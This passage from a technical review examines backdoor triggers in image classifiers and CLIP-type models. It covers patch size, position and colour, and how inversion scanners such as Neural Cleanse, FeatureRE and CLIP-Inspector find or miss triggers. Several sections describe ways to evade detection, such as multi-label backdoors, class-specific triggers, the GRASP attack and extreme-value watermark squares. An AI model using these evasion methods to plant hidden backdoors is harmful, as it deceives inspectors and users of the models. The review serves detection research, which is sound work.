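No patch position worked best on every dataset. On digits and CIFAR-10, the corners gave similar results, and the smaller patches did worse in the middle, where they overlap the object. On the 200-class dataset, however, patches usually worked only in the middle. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because the objects in those photographs are often off-centre, though that doesn't fully explain why patches in the corners failed.

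A patch's colour mattered mainly because it affected contrast with the background. A black patch in the corner of a digit image was a poor trigger because the background there is already black, while a white patch worked.

The size results seem to conflict with those of Pang and colleagues, who found that enlarging the patch from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 on CIFAR-10 added less than 10 points for six of their eight methods. The training procedure may explain much of the difference. Abad and colleagues started from finished networks and retrained only the later layers. With one network, the backdoor barely worked until they retrained more layers, and they concluded that backdoors are more effective when more of the network is trainable. Patch size probably matters most when little of the network can be retrained.

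A trigger doesn't have to be compact. For a plain, mostly transparent trigger of nine pixels, Pang and colleagues measured 72.4% when the pixels formed a square and 97.6% when they were scattered at random. They attribute this to the larger range of patterns available for optimisation, but the plain method doesn't optimise its pattern, so something else must be involved. For null embedding, however, Altınay and colleagues found that scattered pixels did much worse than a square, perhaps because it is easier for a network to learn to detect scattered pixels than to learn to ignore them.

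Measurements from 2026 suggest that a larger patch is not always stronger, though several come from tasks other than classification. *BadBone* (2026), which studies general-purpose image networks that other people adapt to their own tasks, found that larger triggers usually worked better, with attack success rates of up to 98%. It also reports a baseline rate for each size, which rose from 13.46% to 17.02% when the trigger size doubled from 5 to 10, so a raw success rate can exaggerate the benefit of a larger patch.

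Two other studies found that medium-sized triggers worked best. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), which covers sorting unlabelled images into groups, a 50 × 50 patch did more damage than a 40 × 40 or a 60 × 60 one. It reduced accuracy on triggered images from 89.0% to 73.3%, while results on clean images hardly changed at any patch size. The proposed explanation is that an oversized patch covers too much of the picture to act as a simple, stable cue. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) studies image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, and reports that the attack worked best when the trigger was about an eighth as wide as the target object.

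The trigger's position also had less effect in the newer results than in the earlier ones. In one of the segmentation attacks, the success rate was 93.5% with the trigger at the centre of the object, 92.8% elsewhere on it and 90.2% outside it. In a version of the *BadBone* attack that aimed only to cause mistakes, triggers in the centre and in the corner raised the error rate by 42.0 and 41.5 points. The steep losses that Li, Zhai and colleagues saw after a small shift therefore do not occur in every attack.

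*Color Matters* (2026) used masks and sunglasses as triggers on photographs of faces. The models classified hair colour, and several participants trained them jointly on their own data. Triggers were always more effective when their colour was closer to the attacker's chosen label. When the attacker wanted black hair labelled as blond, changing the mask from black to white raised the attack success rate from 84.7% to 91.7%. For blond hair labelled as black, the rate was 99.9% with a black mask and 91.3% with a white one. Clean accuracy stayed between 86.5% and 88.9% for all the masks and sunglasses.

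That pattern may be peculiar to tasks in which colour defines the label. *BadDet+* (2026) compared blue, green, red, yellow and multi-coloured squares on models that locate traffic signs and found very similar success rates. The main difference was that one model's normal performance dropped more noticeably with the multi-coloured square.

### Patches in front of a camera

An attacker can use a sticker to trigger a backdoor without access to the image file, but the patch's position, size and brightness will vary between photos. A backdoor trained on identical copies of the patch may not activate when these vary.

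Li, Zhai and colleagues printed some triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary fixed patch failed, while a backdoor trained on flipped, shrunken and shifted copies of the triggered images succeeded on every photograph. They tested only a few randomly chosen images and reported no success rate, so the experiment shows that a fixed patch can fail when the image is printed and photographed, but not how often.

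The result also weakens the argument from numbers. A sticker has to work at different distances and angles, so the model must respond to many versions of it, and an inspector has less need to find the exact one.

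## Whether inversion finds small patches

Many of the searches an inspector can run with the model's weights are based on Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest change that makes the model give every image the same label. An attacker who keeps the patch small is therefore planting the kind of trigger this method searches for.

### How Neural Cleanse searches

Wang and colleagues treat a backdoor as a shortcut to a label. In a clean road-sign classifier, getting every kind of sign classified as "speed limit" requires changing much of each image. If someone has planted a 4 × 4 trigger for that label, changing 16 pixels is enough. The smallest pattern that works for a label, which is what the inspector has to find, can't be larger than the trigger planted for it.

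The inspector needs the weights and some clean images. For one label t, the search stamps a mask m and a pattern p on the clean images and adjusts both to make this quantity as small as possible:

ℓ(f(x'), t) + c·|m|

Here x' is a stamped image. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model labels x' as t. In the second term, |m| is the sum of the mask values, so an opaque 4 × 4 square counts as 16. The penalty weight c sets how strongly the search favors small masks.

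Suppose one trigger has a mask of 16 and a loss of 0.01, and another has a mask of 100 and a loss of 0.005. With c at 0.001, the totals are 0.026 and 0.105, so the search selects the smaller trigger although it works slightly less well. With c at 1, the smaller trigger would total 16.01. Leaving the images unchanged might give a loss of 10 and a mask of 0, a lower total, so the search would end with no trigger. Neural Cleanse avoids this by adjusting c during the search so that the trigger still sends more than 99% of the clean images to the label.

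Inversion searches usually require the trigger to be small and its pixel values to stay between 0 and 255, according to Wang, Mei and colleagues in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. Such a search can't find a trigger made of pixels with a value of 2000 unless the inspector widens the range.

The inspector then repeats the search for every label, because nobody knows which one the planter chose. A digit classifier needs ten searches. For the classifier of 1,283 faces, each search took 14.6 seconds on average and the whole scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious labels and another 100 chosen at random for comparison.

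### How it decides that a mask is too small

Every label yields some trigger, even in a clean model, because a large enough change can turn any image into anything. The evidence of a backdoor is a mask much smaller than the others from the same model. Neural Cleanse measures this with an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the mask sizes and their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

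Suppose an invented model has five labels, with masks of size 12, 58, 60, 66 and 72. The median size is 60. The distances from it are 48, 2, 0, 6 and 12, and the median of those distances is 6. Multiplying that by 1.4826 gives about 8.9.

| Label | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 48 | 5.40 | Yes |
| B | 58 | 2 | 0.22 | No |
| C | 60 | 0 | 0 | No |
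| D | 66 | 6 | 0.67 | No |
| E | 72 | 12 | 1.35 | No |

If the index used the mean and ordinary standard deviation instead of being based on the median, label A would score only about 1.7 and would not be flagged, because its tiny mask lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

The cut-off in this example is a mask of about 42. If the planter had used a larger trigger and label A's mask had been 45, the label's index would be 1.69, and Neural Cleanse would classify the model as clean.

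### What it found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. In four of the backdoored models, the trigger was a white square covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two had triggers covering 7% of the image and came from the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker has no access to the training set and designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons. The anomaly index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one.

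The recovered masks were smaller than the planted triggers, sometimes by a wide margin:

| Model | Planted trigger, in pixels | Recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Road signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Attack, text and symbol | 3,598 | 574.2 |

For the white squares, the search found a pattern in the right place and of roughly the right shape, though often with missing pixels or the wrong colour. For the Trojan Attack, it found a pattern that looked different from the original trigger and was elsewhere in the image. All six recovered triggers had attack success rates above 97.5%.

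To gauge how closely the recovered triggers matched the planted ones, Wang and colleagues listed the 1% of neurons in a late layer that mattered most for each trigger. They then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the white squares, but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the two Trojan Attack models. In those two models, the search had found a working trigger that used largely different neurons from the planted one.

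When Wang and colleagues gave every pixel of the square a random colour, Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in all four models they tried. It also detected triangles and checkerboards on road signs. This is strong evidence against relying on the number of possible patterns to hide a patch, since a randomly coloured square can take far more patterns than a white one.

Besides the right label, the method flagged 23 innocent ones in the backdoored model of 1,283 faces and one in a Trojan Attack model. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of innocent labels would fall below the cut-off by chance, or about 29 in a model of that size. The clean version of the face model had none, so the normal distribution is a poor guide here. An index of 2 is a working rule, and the 95% confidence that Wang and colleagues attach to it shouldn't be taken literally.

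### What happens as the trigger grows

Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on road signs from 4 × 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 × 16 (25%) to find where detection fails. The recovered mask grew with the square. Beyond 14 × 14 (about 19% of the image), the mask was no longer clearly smaller than those of the uninfected labels, and the anomaly index dropped below 2.

The largest trigger Neural Cleanse can detect depends on the task. It detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the face recognition model, which has 1,283 labels, but only up to 18% in the digit model. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels that have no backdoor. A model with many labels usually needs a larger change to move every image into any one of them, so a planted trigger can be larger and still be noticeably smaller than the changes the other labels require.

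Neural Cleanse detects backdoors by the small size of their triggers. A planter who shrinks a patch from 20% of a road sign to 2% therefore makes it much easier for Neural Cleanse to detect, though harder for a person to see. A patch covering a few per cent of the image is well within the detectable range on all three tasks. Limiting a trigger to a small patch thus seems to put the planter at a disadvantage against an inspector who has the weights, provided the patch uses ordinary pixel values and the rest of the backdoor is conventional.

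An attacker can keep the patch small and still defeat the comparison between labels by planting backdoors in several of them. If three of a hypothetical model's five labels had backdoors and the mask sizes were 12, 14, 15, 66 and 72, the median would be 15 and no small mask would stand out from it. In the road-sign model, Neural Cleanse became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own triggers. In the digit model, it could handle triggers in up to 3 of the 10 labels. The searches still recovered patterns resembling the planted ones, so a person looking at the pictures might catch backdoors that the index missed.

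An attacker can also make the trigger work only on images of one class, such as stop signs. A search that uses images of every class may then find no small trigger. Searching each pair of source and target classes separately addresses this, but 43 road sign classes then require 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues found one such backdoor this way in a digit model and left fuller testing to future work.

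Several small triggers can also share a label. Wang and colleagues planted nine 4 × 4 squares at different positions for one road-sign label, and a single inversion run found only one of them. Finding one is enough to show that the model has a backdoor, but an inspector who stops there would miss the other eight.

### Counting changed pixels instead of shrinking a mask

The sum |m| is an imperfect measure of size, because 16 opaque pixels give the same sum as 160 pixels at one-tenth opacity. The search can therefore end with a faint pattern over much of the image even when a compact patch would have worked.

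In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to search for a pattern that made a CIFAR-10 classifier label planes as dogs. The pattern it found changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them slightly, and worked on 66% of test images. The faint changes mattered, because the success rate fell quickly once Tao and colleagues had removed all but the 150 strongest. Their own method found a pattern that changed only 39 pixels and worked on 83%.

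They blame the multiplication of m by p in the stamping formula. The effect of changing the mask depends on the current pattern and the other way round, so the search easily gets stuck at a mediocre solution. Their version has no mask. It gives each colour value two amounts, one for brightening and one for darkening:

x' = clip(x + up − down)

Here clip cuts the result off at the ends of the valid range, and each amount comes from an S-shaped curve:

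up = 255 × ½(tanh(u) + 1)

The search controls brightening through a variable u, which can be any number, and darkening through a second variable. At u = −3 the pixel brightens by 0.6 on the 0 to 255 scale, at 0 by 127.5, and at 3 by 254.4. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so the search can settle on "no change". Raising u from −3 to −2.9 increases the brightening only from 0.6 to 0.8. If a single curve covered both brightening and darkening, "no change" would be at its steepest part, and the same step would change the pixel by about 25.

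The penalty then applies to the pixel changes themselves. It takes the largest change among each pixel's three colour channels and adds these up over the image. Tao and colleagues thus drop the mask, but their method still favours small triggers, and their detector still compares trigger sizes between labels.

Even so, this method can expose backdoors whose triggers are not small. WaNet is an attack that warps the whole image slightly, and Tao and colleagues ran both searches on the backdoored models that its designers had published:

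| Task | Anomaly index, Neural Cleanse | Anomaly index, Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.51 | 3.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| Road signs | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| Celebrity faces | 1.03 | 3.04 |

The newer search flagged all four models that Neural Cleanse had missed. Tao and colleagues' explanation is that the models had learned low-level traces of the warp, such as curly lines, rather than the warp itself, and a few pixels were enough to imitate those traces. Someone who plants a backdoor without using a small patch may therefore still create one that a small patch can activate.

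Tao and colleagues replaced the search inside K-Arm, a faster relative of Neural Cleanse, and got a modest gain on ordinary patches. K-Arm's accuracy rose by 2 points from close to 90% on 300 models from TrojAI, a US government programme that tested backdoor detectors in successive rounds.

### Searching inside the network

FeatureRE, Wang, Mei and colleagues' method, does not assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. It splits the network after the last convolutional layer, so that the first part turns an image into internal features and the second part turns those features into a label. Because a trigger works whatever else is in the image, Wang, Mei and colleagues infer that it must set a certain group of features to certain values, and that those values decide the label regardless of the other features.

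For each pair of classes, FeatureRE searches for that group of features and for values that make the second part of the network output the target label. At the same time, it trains a small image-editing network to produce pictures that have those features. The edited pictures must stay close to the originals, and the chosen features must vary little from one edited picture to the next. By default, the group can include at most 5% of all features. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the result produces the target label on more than 80% of images.

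So FeatureRE also relies on the trigger being small, but it measures size in features rather than pixels. A planted trigger can change every pixel and still be small in this sense.

Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with older searches on CIFAR-10, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each kind of trigger. The table gives the share of models classified correctly by FeatureRE, K-Arm and TABOR, which adds constraints to the Neural Cleanse search. Calling every model clean would score 50%.

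| Trigger | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, as in *BadNets* | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Photographic filter | 55% | 50% | 93% |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 50% | 73% | 93% |
| A different trigger for each image | 50% | 55% | 95% |

K-Arm found all 20 patches and none of the 20 filters. This is the clearest available comparison between a patch and less local triggers under the same conditions, and it supports the conclusion from the growing squares. The patch was the only trigger that the older methods found reliably, and the only one on which FeatureRE did no better than K-Arm.

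A planter who knows about FeatureRE can make a backdoor harder for it to detect. Wang, Mei and colleagues trained backdoored models with an extra penalty that tied the trigger's features to ordinary ones, and detection accuracy fell to 65%. These models had lower clean accuracy than models with an ordinary patch backdoor (87.4% compared with 94.3%), a drop large enough for a customer to notice, and a lower attack success rate (93.7% compared with almost 100%).

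Searching the features can also make a plain patch harder to find. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a leading method of this type, BTI-DBF, may miss *BadNets* patches because they stand out less among the features than subtler triggers do. BTI-DBF tries to separate the features that support correct answers from those that support the backdoor. Its objective does not limit the size of the first group, which can grow to include every feature and leave none for the backdoor. Xu and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty on the group's size, similar to the one Neural Cleanse applies to pixels.

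The detector BAN adds evidence from the network's weights, which it changes slightly in whatever direction most increases errors on clean images. A backdoored model then misclassifies images mostly as the attacker's chosen label, while a clean model's mistakes are spread across labels. In the paper that introduced it, BAN detected backdoors about 10% more often than BTI-DBF on average.

### Natural triggers and false alarms

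Natural triggers, which nobody planted, are not limited to extreme pixel values. Tao and colleagues give the example of a person who wears the same unusual glasses in every training photograph. The classifier may learn to identify that person by the glasses, and putting them on someone else would then work like a planted trigger. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds.

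Inversion can find triggers as small as planted ones in a classifier with no known backdoor. Tao and colleagues searched a downloaded ImageNet classifier for patterns that made it mistake one class for another. For eight pairs of classes, the patterns changed between 432 and 822 of about 50,000 pixels and worked on 54% to 72% of new images. The white square that Wang and colleagues planted as a trigger in a face classifier covered 576 pixels in images of the same size.

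Size alone can't distinguish planted triggers from natural ones, but it helps to check how many classes a trigger works on and how often it succeeds. The planted square worked on nearly every image of every class, whereas each natural pattern had to work on only one class and failed on at least a quarter of its images. This check is less useful when the planted trigger is also meant to work on only one class, because the inspector then has to search each pair of source and target classes separately, and those searches also find small natural triggers.

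A search that finds smaller triggers makes this problem worse, because it finds smaller ones in clean models too. An inspector who switches to such a search has to reset the threshold. Neural Cleanse needed about 26,000 pixels for the same ImageNet pairs, so an inspector would hardly have mistaken its results for patches.

Reese and colleagues say natural triggers caused substantial numbers of false alarms in TrojAI, and were common in models trained without adversarial training, as in round 2. (Adversarial training adds deliberately misleading images with correct labels, which makes a model less easily swayed by small changes.) One response, Ex-Ray, checks whether a recovered trigger merely imitates the normal difference between two classes:

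1. It takes clean images of both classes and finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between the two, also swap the labels. These neurons represent the natural difference.
2. It repeats the comparison between images of the first class and the same images with the recovered trigger on them.
3. If the two sets of neurons overlap substantially, it treats the trigger as natural.

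Adding the Ex-Ray check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of ABS, another scanner, by 17% to 41%. These large gains show that many of the earlier errors came from natural triggers. But an attacker could choose a trigger that resembles a real feature of the target class, and Ex-Ray might then mistake it for a natural one.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the inspector wants to know. A user deciding whether a model is safe should worry about a natural trigger too, because an attacker can exploit it as well as a planted one, as Reese and colleagues point out. But a natural trigger misleads a thief trying to locate an owner's mark, or someone who wants to accuse a supplier of sabotage.

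### The TrojAI programme's verdict

TrojAI began in 2020 and focused on detecting backdoors in finished models. Its final report calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was faster but much less effective on large models than on small ones.

Results for image classifiers support searching for compact triggers. In rounds 1 and 4, TopoTrigger significantly outperformed other published work of the time. It favours triggers that form few separate pieces, which rules out scattered specks, and it collects several different candidates for each model. A second network then predicts from their shape, colour and effect whether the model has a backdoor. This network has to be trained on example models, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold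 increase in their number. Someone with a single suspect model and no others to train on could not use the method in this form.

The K-Arm paper shows that trigger size can mislead if the search stops too soon. In one TrojAI model, the backdoor's target label had the smallest trigger after the first round of optimisation, but in another, its trigger was larger than many others until the fifth. At each step, K-Arm works on the label that looks most promising based on how small its trigger is and how fast it is shrinking, with some randomness so that it doesn't abandon the right label. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS and slightly improved accuracy.

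The later image rounds cover object detectors, which find and label several objects in one image. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a backdoor detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect backdoor detector scores 1.

| Round | Models | Result for the patch-based scanner ODSCAN |
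|---|---|---|
| 10 | Two designs, one image collection | 0.951, second place |
| 13 | Several designs and image collections | 0.926, first place |

In round 10, scanners had ten minutes for each model. Older methods such as Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average because they had to search many combinations of objects, boxes and labels. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds. It makes the search easier by looking only for polygon-shaped patches, on the grounds that attackers of object detectors mostly use triggers they can attach to a physical object.

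An attacker might keep the patch small and still escape detection by training the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger, so that only the exact pattern works. Searches against such backdoors often recover patterns that succeed only 50% to 70% of the time. Natural patches in clean object detectors can also exceed 50%, which makes the two kinds of patch hard to tell apart. ODSCAN separates them by also measuring the model's confidence in each box. Another attack, GRASP, changes how the model's output varies around the trigger, which removes the gradient information that a search uses to find it. Reese and colleagues say GRASP evaded gradient-based searches without weakening the backdoor.

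Searches that work directly on the image may reconstruct complex triggers incompletely or wrongly. Techniques developed for one kind of AI also often fail on another, so the programme's success with patches does not guarantee success on a different type of model, even one that also classifies images.

### CLIP-type models

CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, classifies an image by picking the class name whose internal representation is closest to the image's. A company can adapt CLIP cheaply by prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a small extra network to adjust the text prompt for each image. A supplier who does this work can hide a backdoor in the extra network.

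*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for such models that makes the opposite assumption to Neural Cleanse. It lets the trigger cover the whole image but allows each pixel to change by at most 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. For each label, it searches for a faint pattern that raises that label's score above every other label's on 1,000 unlabelled, unrelated pictures. It treats a label as suspicious if the pattern works often and is easy to find.

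They tested it on ten image collections, with one clean and four backdoored models for each, and adapted the two older searches for comparison:

| Method | AUROC | Target labels found, out of 40 | Innocent labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.495 | 4 | 140 |
| Tao and colleagues | 0.687 | 24 | 55 |
| CLIP-Inspector | 0.973 | 37 | 3 |

CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, while Neural Cleanse did no better than chance. However, none of the four main attacks used a plain patch like those in *BadNets*. Their triggers were faint, blended, warped, or sparse and nearly invisible. The result therefore shows how a search for patches performs when the attacker isn't limited to them, but leaves open how well it would find a patch in the same kind of model.

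In a smaller test, Jindal and colleagues planted backdoors in CLIP's image encoder with three blended patterns, including a patch of random noise. CLIP-Inspector correctly identified all of these models without adjustment. A search for faint, image-wide changes can apparently also expose some local triggers, though three patterns are too few to estimate how often.

In tests with faint triggers, training the model to respond only to the exact trigger lowered the backdoor's success rate by 30 to 40 points, and CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoor reliably.

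CLIP-Inspector made three errors, all on datasets whose classes the model already confused, such as types of aircraft. One was a false alarm among only ten clean models. The triggers it recovered were much weaker with 100 images than with 1,000. Nobody has tested it on triggers that are meaningful objects.

GARD, which also concerns CLIP-type models, includes a diagnostic comparing local and global triggers. A search for patch-shaped triggers identified the right target label for a local trigger but the wrong one for a global trigger. A single diagnostic can't give an error rate, but this one shows that the search can return a wrong label rather than none. That could lead an inspector to repair a label that nobody attacked and deploy the model with its backdoor intact, whereas finding nothing might have led them to try another method.

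## Whether inversion finds out-of-range triggers

Neural Cleanse can't reconstruct a pixel value of 2000, because its search never tries one. Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, the program behind the method, calculates every trial pixel as

p = 255 × ½(tanh(u) + 1)

The search can set u to any number, but the formula keeps the resulting pixel value between 0 and 255. For digit images, the program then divides by 255, so the network never receives a value above 1. An inspector who wants to try 2000 on that scale has to change the formula.

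Li and colleagues tested their ownership marks against both the standard search and a version with a wider range. The searcher in these tests represents a thief who wants to find and remove the mark. Four of the five researchers had also worked on Neural Cleanse, so they knew the method well, but they were also testing their mark against a detector they had helped develop.

### Results of the two searches

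The tests used ten marked and ten unmarked models for each of six tasks. Four tasks use images, one uses spoken digits, and one uses motion-sensor readings. The table gives the average anomaly index, with standard deviations. As before, a model with an index above 2 counts as backdoored.

| Task | Standard search, unmarked | Standard search, marked | Widened search, unmarked | Widened search, marked |
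|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.8 ± 1.1 | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 1.6 ± 0.5 |
| Faces | 2.0 ± 0.6 | 1.7 ± 0.3 | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 1.8 ± 0.4 |
| Road signs | 2.1 ± 0.5 | 1.8 ± 0.3 | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 1.8 ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 1.4 ± 0.6 | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 1.6 ± 0.6 |
| Spoken digits | 1.9 ± 0.9 | 1.8 ± 0.5 | 2.0 ± 0.6 | 1.8 ± 0.6 |
| Motion sensors | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |

With the standard search, the average score for marked models was below 2 on every task. The six ordinary backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested all scored above 3.

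Li and colleagues say the index is below 2 across all marked models, but this is probably true only of the averages. The ten spoken-digit scores could all be below 2 only if one or two were very low and the rest just under 2.

The unmarked models had an average index of 2.0 on faces and 2.1 on road signs, which suggests that the standard search gave many false alarms. An index of 2 is therefore not a dependable cut-off for these models, although Wang and colleagues' clean models had stayed below 2 on both tasks.

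For the second test, Li and colleagues let the pattern take any value from −2000 to 2000. This put the planted square within reach, but the search did no better:

| | Index above 2 | Index of 2 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Marked models | 6 | 54 |
| Unmarked models | 11 | 49 |

The six flags on marked models are no evidence of detection, because the search flagged unmarked models more often. An inspector who trusted the index would have classified 55 of the 120 models correctly, fewer than the 60 they would get right by calling every model unmarked. (The difference between 6 and 11 doesn't show that marking lowers the index either. If marking had no effect, a gap at least this large would still arise about three times in ten.)

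The search also picked the wrong label in all six marked models that it flagged, so it didn't identify the owner's label in any of the 60. It might still work on a small share of such models, since a method that succeeded on 5% of them would fail on 60 in a row about one time in twenty.

### Why the standard search finds nothing

The limited range explains why the standard search can't recover the planted square, but not why it found no substitute. Neural Cleanse found working triggers for the Trojan Attack that looked nothing like the originals, so it could in principle have found a pattern of ordinary pixel values that activated the owner's mark.

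There may be no pattern within the normal pixel range that activates the backdoor. In a purely linear model, a square with pixel values of ±2000 that adds 200 to a label's score adds only 0.1 when its values shrink to ±1. Training can thus produce a model that responds reliably to the extreme square but barely responds to the same square in ordinary black and white. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only a tendency.

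If inversion misses out-of-range triggers, this matters more to a thief trying to find the watermark in a stolen model than to a user. When the user's software passes only valid pixel values to the model, those images can't activate the backdoor that inversion missed.

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, that Neural Cleanse searches for small changes and their square is a large one. They measure its size by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This distance is about 12,000 for 36 pixels changed by about 2000 each, compared with 28 for turning an entire 28 × 28 image from black to white.

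Neural Cleanse measures a trigger's size by its mask alone. Its penalty is the sum of the mask values, which is 36 for an opaque 6 × 6 square whether the pixels are white or have a value of 2000. Wang's program has an optional L2 setting, but that too applies only to the mask. By this measure, the square is a small trigger. It covers 4.6% of a digit image, and Neural Cleanse detected ordinary squares covering up to 18% of one.

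The explanation would better suit some other methods, such as FeatureRE, which requires each edited picture to stay close to the original. Wang, Mei and colleagues measure the difference by mean squared error, the average of the squared pixel changes. Stamping the extreme square on a black digit image gives an error of about 184,000, compared with 1 for turning the whole image white. An inspector who widened FeatureRE's pixel range would also have to change this requirement.

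### Why the widened search may have failed

Li and colleagues attribute the false alarms in unmarked models to natural triggers, which are far more numerous in a range of −2000 to 2000 than in the valid range. Natural triggers could also explain the missed marks, and the paper's appendix contains good evidence for this.

In preparation for another experiment, they generated random extreme squares and measured how often each one sent images to a label chosen for it. Nobody had yet trained the marked models on these squares. On CIFAR-10, the average rate was 11.0%, with a standard deviation of 31.3 points. That spread is exactly what one would expect if each square sent either all images to its label or none, since √(0.11 × 0.89) is 0.313. The digit models fit the same pattern, with an average of 6.9% and a standard deviation of 25.2 points. (The appendix table appears to have its "true" and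 "null" headings swapped, because its figures for the owner's mark contradict the main results unless one swaps them back.)

An unplanted square can therefore control a marked model as completely as the planted one. Neural Cleanse works only if the backdoored label needs a much smaller mask than the others. If random 36-pixel squares can together reach all ten labels, no label needs a mask larger than 36 pixels, and there is no reason to expect the owner's label to stand out. If the squares mostly reach a few labels, those labels may get unusually small masks. The search would then flag a label that the owner never chose, as happened in the six flagged models.

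The penalty itself creates another difficulty, which Li and colleagues don't discuss. In the stamping formula, a pixel's new value depends on the mask multiplied by the pattern, but Neural Cleanse penalises the mask alone. With a pattern value of 2000, a mask value of 0.0005 is enough to turn a black pixel white:

| Change to a black 28 × 28 image | Mask total, standard search | Mask total, widened search |
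|---|---|---|
| Turn 36 pixels white | 36 | 0.018 |
| Turn all 784 pixels white | 784 | 0.39 |
| Stamp the square of ±2000 | Impossible | 36 |

The widened search can thus brighten an entire image with a mask penalty about a ninetieth of the planted square's. Such a faint mask can't erase the digit underneath, but the added brightness can overwhelm it. Adding 10 to every pixel incurs a penalty of only 3.9, compared with 36 for the square. Because the penalty no longer favors compact triggers, even a perfect search could return a faint pattern covering the whole image instead of the owner's square.

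This assumes that the widened version kept the original penalty and allowed mask values between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues say briefly that they enlarged the search range and reran the experiments, which suggests that it did. An inspector could avoid the problem by allowing only mask values of 0 and 1, or by counting the pixels that change.

The search may also have failed because it got stuck on a mediocre trigger. Tao and colleagues found that this often happens to Neural Cleanse even at ordinary pixel values. In ten runs on one CIFAR-10 model, a large share of the mask values ended up between 0 and 0.1. They suspect that the search is even harder on backdoored models, because learning the planted behaviour on top of the normal task makes a model's decision boundaries more complicated.

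A wider range would probably make this worse. If the search moves u from 0 to 0.1, the pixel brightens by 0.05 on the usual scale. With a range of −2000 to 2000, the same step changes it by about 199, skipping past every ordinary pixel value. Even a faint mask value of 0.1 can raise a pixel by about 200.

Saturation could then stop the search altogether, because Wang's program computes the loss from the rounded probabilities rather than the scores. The penalty doesn't help, because its weight is 0 until the pattern has worked on at least 99% of images for ten rounds in a row.

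If the program finds no pattern that works on 99% of images, by default it returns the last mask it tried. The anomaly index would then compare the sizes of unfinished masks, which have little to do with any backdoor. This could produce scattered flags on both marked and unmarked models, with the wrong labels.

It isn't known how closely the widened version followed the published program, so this remains a possible explanation. An inspector could easily fix this problem by computing the loss from the scores and discarding failed searches, and could fix the penalty too. Natural triggers are the more serious obstacle because they come from the model rather than the software.

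Three checks would help to separate these causes:

1. Run the widened search on a model with an ordinary white-square backdoor. If it misses a trigger that the standard search finds, the search is at fault. Li and colleagues report no such check, so their result can't rule this out.
2. Start the search from the owner's own square. If it stays there, but never gets there from a random start, the optimisation is at fault. If it moves to a pattern with a lower mask total, the planted square wasn't the best answer by the search's own measure.
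3. Look at the mask size and success rate for every label. Natural triggers should give small masks that work for many labels. A search that is stuck should give masks that don't work.

### ABS

Li and colleagues also tried ABS, a scanner that stimulates neurons inside the network and checks for abnormal outputs. When a neuron looks suspicious, ABS searches for a trigger that activates it. It detected none of the marks in ten CIFAR-10 models.

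The only public version of ABS was a program for CIFAR-10, released without source code. Its developers declined to release more, so Li and colleagues asked them to run their private version on two road-sign models. The developers found no trigger there either. This small test is the only one in the evidence that another group ran.

Twelve marked models on two tasks are too few to establish that ABS can't find such marks. Even if ABS could find a quarter of such marks, it would miss all ten in the CIFAR-10 test about 6% of the time.

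ABS may also have failed for the same reason as the standard Neural Cleanse search, which is that it only tried pixel values between 0 and 255. Tao and colleagues list ABS among the methods built on Neural Cleanse's combination of mask and pattern, and these methods usually keep pixel values in that range. Li and colleagues describe widening the range only for Neural Cleanse. They probably could not have widened it for ABS, because they did not have its source code.

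### A search built for extreme values

The widened search was adapted from a tool for finding ordinary patches. Li and colleagues assume that a thief knows their scheme, and an inspector who also knew it could design a search around it. That search would set every pixel under the mask to either −2000 or 2000, and its penalty would be based on the number of pixels in the mask.

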